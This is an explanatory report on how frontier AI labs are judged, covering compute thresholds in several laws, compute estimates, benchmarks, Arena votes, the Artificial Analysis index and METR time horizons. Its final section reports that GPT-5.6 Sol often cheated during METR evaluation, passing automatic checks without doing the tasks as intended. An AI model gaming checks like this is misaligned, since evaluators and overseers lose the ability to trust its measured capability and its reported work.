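# How AI labs' frontier status is judged, and what shapes their claims about AGI

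## What is a frontier AI lab, and why does the label matter?

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that repeatedly trains general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Most of these labs are companies. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) appear on nearly every list. A dozen or more others, many of them Chinese, appear on only some lists.

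The term moved from research into policy in 2023. The journalist Rijo recounts in *Explaining frontier model* (2026) that in July of that year, Markus Anderljung and co-authors applied it to highly capable models that might pose severe risks to public safety. Twenty days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The term now appears in statutes, company announcements and investors' research, with slightly different meanings in each.

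### Models, training and AGI

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It relies on a huge quantity of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than rules written by hand. During training, the developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which takes less computing and much human labour, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. A product then combines one or more models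 with other software. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so it is a rough proxy for capability. It has become a rougher one because, as Bengio and colleagues report, more of the improvement since January 2025 has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. Building a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few organisations try.

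A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Scores are too high if the test questions have leaked into the training data, and even without leaks they often overstate how useful a model is in practice. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through its own apps and interfaces.

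Bengio and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The labs' definitions differ from this one and from each other. AGI is defined by comparison with people, while the frontier is defined by comparison with other models. The frontier has therefore existed for as long as general-purpose models have, whether or not any of them came close to AGI.

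### A frontier that moves

A model can lose its frontier status without any change to its weights, because the label depends on how it compares with other models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, uses a similar definition, requiring performance no more than a year behind the best across a broad set of benchmarks. If a company releases the world's best model in January and a rival releases a better one in March, the January model stays at the frontier under either definition until the following March.

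The one-year allowance sets the bar where the leaders stood twelve months ago, so the size of the frontier category depends on the pace of progress, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If progress slows, the bar is close to today's best and very few models clear it, but if progress speeds up, the category fills with models that nobody would call leading. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. On those figures, a model could manage tasks a third as long as the leaders' and still count as frontier.

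Journalists and investors usually mean something narrower, the best models of the moment, and by that definition a model may count as frontier for only months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among their examples of current language systems. By September, the research group Epoch AI was running a test on "four frontier models", all newer: two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models, according to *Leading AI companies*, its page of data and reports. Turnover can be even faster among open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes a week in October when Reflection and Mistral announced scores for new models, and Meta published the weights of a smarter one before either had published its own.

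The word "frontier" can also cause confusion because it can describe either a released model, which outsiders can use and test, or a developer. A developer can keep the label after its latest model has fallen behind, since it may still have the staff, chips and money to catch up. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier developer" for companies that train frontier models themselves or significantly extend what the models can do, which excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model.

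People also use the word "frontier" for unreleased models. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model unavailable to the public solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and in November 2026 the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) discussed in *AI* why insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their companies' unreleased models can do. Brundage and colleagues expect some developers to use certain dangerous systems only in-house. Outsiders' knowledge of such models depends mostly on what the company chooses to disclose. A ranking of released models may therefore place a lab too low, and outsiders can't easily contradict a lab that hints it has a stronger unreleased model.

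### Who is usually on the list

No agreed definition settles which labs count as frontier labs. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reaches that conclusion after comparing several candidates, and also records the complaint that the term draws attention away from existing harms and towards hypothetical catastrophes. Epoch AI, which publishes some of the most detailed public figures on the industry, says in the notes to its *AI companies* dataset that "there are currently no formal criteria for selection." It gave priority to companies whose models are near the frontier or which are among the most commercially significant, so a company can be included because of its sales. Epoch AI had not yet covered the Chinese company Alibaba because too little data was available, so Alibaba's absence is not evidence of how good its models are.

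Counts vary accordingly. Parekh sees "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three main contestants, adding Google. Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, a research note for investors, has a "Frontier Five". *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a far longer table, which takes in Black Forest Labs, a German company known for generating images; on a definition that requires general-purpose models, it would not belong. The organisations that come up most often at the end of 2026 are these:

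| Lab | Home | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude |
| Google DeepMind | Britain; owner in the United States | Gemini |
| xAI | United States | Grok |
| Meta | United States | Muse |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi |
| Z.ai (also Zhipu) | China | GLM |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large |

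Only the top three rows are close to uncontroversial. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues classed Meta, Mistral and xAI as "fast followers". Gul calls xAI a "model-first" frontier lab, like OpenAI and Anthropic, but in the same paragraph leaves it out of the three-company contest at the front. Meta claimed frontier status in October, when it launched a model called Muse Wonder. In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026), Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI division, describes the new family as "true frontier models". The evidence at launch was benchmark results that Meta itself had posted, and Fried said independent testing was what to watch for. Nine days later the analyst Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, was already calling Muse Wonder Meta's first model at the frontier.

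Mistral's claim to frontier status depends on which models its own are compared with. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated Mistral Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* calls Mistral "Europe's leading frontier lab", though "Europe's leading" is a much safer description than "frontier lab".

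It is also hard to decide how many Chinese companies to include. Gul names ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, StepFun, MiniMax and several more with their own model families, and argues that China has dozens of companies producing competitive models while the United States has a handful. Some of the evidence is about popularity, such as a model that the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026, which reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within the month. This shows that developers were using the model, perhaps because it was cheap, but one popular release does not make a company a frontier lab in the sense of one that reaches the frontier repeatedly. Whether the stronger Chinese labs qualify depends largely on the definition. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed leaders.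 If a lab trailed by that much in every area, it would count as frontier under a one-year rule but not under a definition that requires being among the best today.

Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the table, but both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Epoch AI lists them under cloud computing. The mismatch arises because the Forum, according to its *Membership* page, asks for evidence that a firm can develop *or deploy* frontier models at scale. A company that runs other people's models in its data centres can meet the second condition.

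A lab's nationality can also be unclear. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google, an American company, and Epoch AI counts its staff as Google's main AI division. It is reasonable to call the lab at least partly British when discussing where frontier researchers work or which government could most easily inspect them, and American when discussing who controls the budget and the chips. Claims about how labs "outside the United States" are doing depend heavily on whether they include Google DeepMind, because without it no European lab has an uncontested place near the top.

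### What hangs on the label

Some of the consequences are legal. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that legislators must define the phrase because its meaning "is not self-evident", and a company unsure whether a law covers it may spend heavily on needless compliance or break the law by accident. California and New York therefore use a threshold of training compute, with a revenue test for the largest developers, so a company's duties do not depend on what it calls itself in its advertising. In California, according to Rijo, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours where the danger is imminent.

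*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and one would require approval before any advanced model is released.

The frontier label is worth money with customers and investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Parekh puts the value of OpenAI, which is still private, at about $1.25 trillion, and annualized revenue at roughly $81 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the two companies' combined AI revenue. How much the label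 contributes is hard to say, because these figures also reflect the quality of the models, the size of the sales force and access to rich markets. Meta shows that a reputation for being at the frontier is not enough by itself. Patience accepts that Meta's Muse Wonder is at the frontier, but points out that the company has no cloud business or enterprise sales force through which to sell it.

Labs also compete for researchers. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists talent among the things they are racing for, along with AGI and high test scores. Meta spent heavily to assemble its research team, and Fried treats the October models as a test of whether that spending worked. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems have only a few possible employers, and being known as one of them helps a company recruit.

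Governments also listen to recognised frontier labs, so these companies have a part in shaping the rules meant to bind them. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. The Forum, which is funded by its members' fees, has a mandate to support the development of safety standards and share information with governments. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-wide body to test frontier models, and Siegler notes that heads of other AI companies have endorsed the proposal.

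The same companies tell governments, investors and recruits that something much larger is close. In December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people in control of the future "as we approach superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. Mark Zuckerberg has made "personal superintelligence" Meta's long-term aim. Statements like these can bring in capital, staff and political influence, which is a reason to check them but not evidence that they are false. This report therefore asks which labs are at the frontier, on measures that don't depend on their own word, and how far to trust what those labs say about AGI.

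## Which developers do laws and industry bodies count as frontier developers?

Most laws that single out frontier developers do so by training compute. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set it at 10^26, ten times higher. In the American states, compute alone determines whether a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to be covered, but its developer can contest this, and the regulator can also designate a model below the threshold. In South Korea, a model must meet three conditions, one of which is compute.

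| Jurisdiction | Compute line | What else matters | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | Developer can contest; Commission can designate models below the line | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | More duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 FLOP | Same revenue test; some link to the state | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | Same revenue test; yearly outside audits | January 2027, audits 2028 |
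| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology; potential for wide impact | January 2026 |

### The European Union

The closest equivalent to a "frontier" category in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Elsewhere, the Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the compute threshold is a proxy for how a model compares with others.

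The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will cross it. Because labs allocate chips well ahead, the notice can be due before training starts. The developer may use actual or forecast benchmark scores to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties apply while the Commission decides. Safety measures do not support this argument, since a model with good safeguards can still have dangerous abilities.

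The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. Its criteria, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a model that used little compute could come under scrutiny solely because it is widely used.

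### The American states and Washington

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, so a lab can qualify before it releases anything. It also stays a frontier developer after rivals overtake it, whereas under the Frontier Model Forum's definition a model loses its frontier status within about a year of being surpassed.

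Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A *large* frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a lab with few sales can be large if the rest of its group has enough revenue. DeepSeek's founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total.

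The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds in almost the same words. Illinois's governor signed a third version, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws apply from January 2027, though in Illinois the duties to publish a framework and hire auditors don't start until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

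In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, also requires the state to publish a list of the companies that have filed. That list may become the closest thing to an official American register of frontier labs. However, it will depend on companies' own compute figures, so a lab that wrongly places itself below the compute threshold won't be on it.

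There is no federal equivalent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also used the 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In a May memo for the think tank Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) wrote that the federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models. As of December, bills that would change this are still before Congress. A White House body set the year-end deadline for hiring safety auditors, and no statute backs it.

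### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, lists its conditions for treating a model as frontier: at least 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, state-of-the-art technology, and the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Because the technology must be state-of-the-art, an old model that once led the field could drop out of this category, which can't happen in California. Penalties are light, with fines capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry in charge has promised a year's grace before it imposes any.

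### Working out a model's compute

If a developer publishes the right numbers, anyone can check which lines a model crosses. For most language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The 6 is there because processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

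DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission gives the formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token, so it multiplies by the total number of parameters. Doing the same for DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much and well over the EU threshold.

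A second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. To reach 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the chips must have run at about a third of their peak speed, which is believable. A regulator who knows how many chips a lab has can use this method to catch an implausibly low claim.

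The rules on which compute to count are more open to dispute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute it spent generating private synthetic data, including data it discarded. It need not count failed experiments or, in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, the compute used to train the parent. A lab can therefore use distillation to give a new model some of the parent's ability while counting only a fraction of the parent's compute. The guidelines also allow the estimate to be off by up to 30%.

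The formula multiplies active parameters by training data, so doubling both quadruples the compute. A successor to DeepSeek-V3 that doubled both would need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold but only about an eighth of California's.

### How well compute tracks capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models' results on many benchmarks onto one scale. Listing those scores alongside compute estimates shows which developers the legal thresholds cover. The figures below are from Epoch AI, which labels the ones marked with an asterisk as speculative.

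| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 | EU |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 | Both |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 * | 147.4 | Both |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 | None |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 * | 150.0 | EU |
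| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 * | 145.3 | EU |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 | None |

Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only 2.4 points higher, and Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap. The compute estimate for Grok 4 could easily be off by a factor of three, but Grok 4 would still have taken at least about 40 times as much. Kimi had the advantage of coming out four months later, after training methods had advanced.

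GPT-5 is a more awkward case for the American state laws because it has the highest score in the table but, on Epoch AI's estimate, used less than 10^26 operations in training. It would therefore not be a frontier model in California, though OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if any of its other models had crossed that threshold. Grok 3 counts as a frontier model, although it scores below three Chinese models that used far less compute.

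Alibaba's two Qwen3 models have the same score, although the larger took about three times as much compute and is the only one above the EU threshold. That comparison favors the smaller model because Epoch AI tested a version of it that reasons at length before answering. The difference between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 is harder to dismiss. Two years of better methods let DeepSeek build a much more capable model than GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute, yet a fixed threshold covers only GPT-4.

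A fixed threshold will also cover more and more models. Sexton, drawing on Epoch AI's counts, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025, but only a handful had passed 10^26. Sexton also reports projections that 239 models will exceed 10^26 by 2030. Few of those will be close to the best models of their time.

Compute is also harder to verify than its supporters suggest, because many leading labs no longer publish the inputs needed to calculate it. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all from late 2025, as unknown. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported the South Korean government's position that no model in the world had yet reached 10^26 operations. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were already out by then, and Epoch AI estimates that both used well over that amount. xAI hasn't published a full account of their training compute,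 so outsiders can't determine whether the government or Epoch AI was right.

### Why legislators still use it

Compute is attractive mainly because a lab knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that a threshold number of operations is simple to apply and hard to manipulate. SB 53 reflects the same priorities by requiring California's technology department, in its annual review of the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first review is due by January 1, 2027, but the department can only recommend a new threshold to the legislature.

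The 10^26 threshold made more sense when officials chose it. The most capable models at the time had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold covered only models that used more compute than any yet built. The paper cautions that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk.

Lawyers have proposed testing capability directly. A draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. Legislators later replaced the capability test, which had widened the bill's coverage, with a $100 million cost floor that narrowed it. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Testing for risk would be even closer to legislators' concerns, but risk is harder to measure than capability.

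Another proposal is to define frontier models by how little regulators know about them. American chemicals law similarly treats a substance as "new", and requires permission for it, until it appears on a government list. A model would stop being a frontier model once officials understood it well enough. Somebody would have to decide when that was, and labs would presumably press for that decision to come early. Frontier models could also be defined by their number of users, though that alone is weak evidence of what a model can do.

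Legislators need a way to update whichever test they choose. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed. Officials repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary computers overtook it, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports that US federal agencies take from six months to more than four years to issue a rule. A model could gain and lose frontier status under the twelve-month definitions before an agency issued its rule.

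The EU uses compute to trigger regulation and capability to correct the result, which fits the evidence better than a compute threshold alone. This approach could cover a capable model below the threshold, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, and exempt an outdated one above it, such as GPT-4. But it also gives regulators discretion, so a developer below the threshold can't be sure that it will stay outside the law's scope.

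### Foreign labs and published weights

None of these laws exempts a lab because it is foreign. The EU's applies to anyone who supplies a model commercially in the EU, even if they charge nothing and have no European revenue, and the European Commission's guidelines count direct downloads as supply. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. A Chinese company that only publishes weights could therefore owe the full set of duties, starting with appointing a representative in the EU. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking fall below the threshold for presumed systemic risk, while Qwen3-Max would meet it if Alibaba offered the model in the EU.

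SB 53's definitions don't require a developer to be in California, and the $500 million in revenue can come from anywhere. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, which describes publishing its weights. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model that New Yorkers download and run seems to qualify, though no court has ruled on this yet.

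In New York and Illinois, the main fines apply only to large frontier developers. American companies that merely host a foreign model or build products on it are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If a foreign lab with modest revenue published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the two states might have nobody to fine.

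South Korea's law covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in the country. A company without a Korean address needs a local representative only if it has more than 1 trillion won in annual revenue (about $700 million), more than 10 billion won from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. A lab that only gives away its model weights might meet none of these conditions. For now, location doesn't matter in most cases, because the open Chinese models in the table are far below the South Korean and American compute thresholds.

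### Membership and pledges

A company can also gain frontier status by joining the Frontier Model Forum, which expects members to show a commitment to safety as well as technical ability. Its six members are all American. xAI, Mistral and every Chinese lab are outside it, but some of them may never have applied, so their absence is weak evidence about their models.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, drew a wider group. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The document describes frontier AI as matching or exceeding the most advanced models, but companies did not have to pass any test to sign. IBM, Samsung and the South Korean internet company Naver joined OpenAI, Anthropic and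 Google. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, but its signature is a poor guide to its rank among Chinese labs. Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May 2026 includes one from DeepSeek, which was not among the sixteen, and none from Z.ai.

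## How is a lab's capability measured?

Evaluators have to test models directly, because neither training compute nor a signed pledge shows what a model can do. They give different models the same tasks and score the results. There are several ways to turn those scores into a ranking, and nearly all of them rate individual models, so a lab's standing usually rests on its best released model.

### Single benchmarks

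The score on a single benchmark is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. It separates the leading models only while they still fail some of the tasks. On Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to rank them. Testers respond to saturation by writing harder tests, so models released two years apart often have few test results in common.

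A model's score also depends on how it is run. For anything longer than answering a question, a model needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools, passes back the results and ends the run. It also needs a token budget, which limits how much text it may produce. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on an interactive reasoning benchmark, but came close to a perfect score with a custom adapter. Two testers can therefore get very different results from the same model without cheating. Using the same scaffold for every model removes one source of unfairness but can introduce another, since the scaffold may suit some models better than others.

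### Human votes

Arena is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena then looks for the set of ratings that best explains all the votes. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would change nothing.

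Leads near the top are much smaller than that. According to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026), Arena's July 2026 ranking for front-end code (the visible part of a website) had Moonshot's Kimi K3 first with 1,679 points, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618. Kimi's 48-point lead over Claude corresponds to winning about 57% of votes between the two (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.12))), and Claude's 13-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol corresponds to about 52%.

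Voters favor what they can appreciate at a glance. That is a reasonable test of a web page, but few voters can tell whether a long proof is correct. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) points out that in the month Kimi K3 led the web-page ranking, it did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Labs can also tune models to please voters.

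### Weighted averages

The obvious remedy for the narrowness of one test is to average several. Artificial Analysis publishes the best-known average, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, in use in late November 2026, combines nine tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives their weights:

| Category | Tests and weights | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
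| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | Produce files for business projects, run workflows across office apps, answer from long documents |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% | Change code in open-source projects, complete tasks on a command line |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% | Complete scientific tasks on a command line, solve physics problems |
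| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | Recall facts without inventing any, answer very hard exam questions |

The tests are in English and mostly text, so they don't measure a lab's strength in speech or other languages, which Artificial Analysis tests separately.

Each component involves a good deal of judgement. In AA-Briefcase, a model gets the files for a simulated business project and up to 500 steps, without internet access, to produce the documents a client would want. AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mark the work against a checklist and compare pairs of submissions for depth of analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce the risk of a judge favouring models from its own lab, but no other lab has a model on the panel. It turns the results into an Elo score, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A 400-point Elo lead, equivalent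 to odds of ten to one, therefore adds 20 percentage points on this test and three points on the whole index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead add six points to the index.

scaling01 objects to choosing the weights by hand at all. In the version current in July 2026, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the total, and the average took no account of how difficult each test was or how well it told models apart. On this view the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index has limitations, but is confident that it is a more useful summary than any other in existence.

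An average also hides uneven performance across tasks. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of the results, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0, the average of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A company that wants a model for office documents has little reason to care about the science score, but that score counts for a quarter of the average.

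Anthropic has led the index since at least June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55, and no open-weight model above 44. Kimi K3 reached 57 in July, just behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that a minor update, mostly to the AI graders, had raised scores slightly. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder 44. The five-point rise in Anthropic's best score since June doesn't measure progress exactly, because Artificial Analysis changed the index in between.

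### Task length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in hours instead of percentages. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model should have a 50% chance of completing.

METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

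chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has odds of two to one on a one-hour task and four to one, or 80%, on a half-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour.

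The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, although it is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

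| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on scoring |

The last three rows are much less precise than the first two because few of the tasks are hard enough for those models. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, but The Decoder notes that only five take 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Understanding AI explains that when a model solves some of the hardest tasks, almost no tasks remain that could set an upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein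 has called the measurement "extremely noisy." Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often has to guess how long people need for long tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem because it often cheated, passing the automatic checks without doing the task as intended. R&D World reports three results, which depend on how the cheating attempts are treated. Counting them as failures, METR's normal rule, gives 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. METR (2026) also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account of the evaluation before publication.

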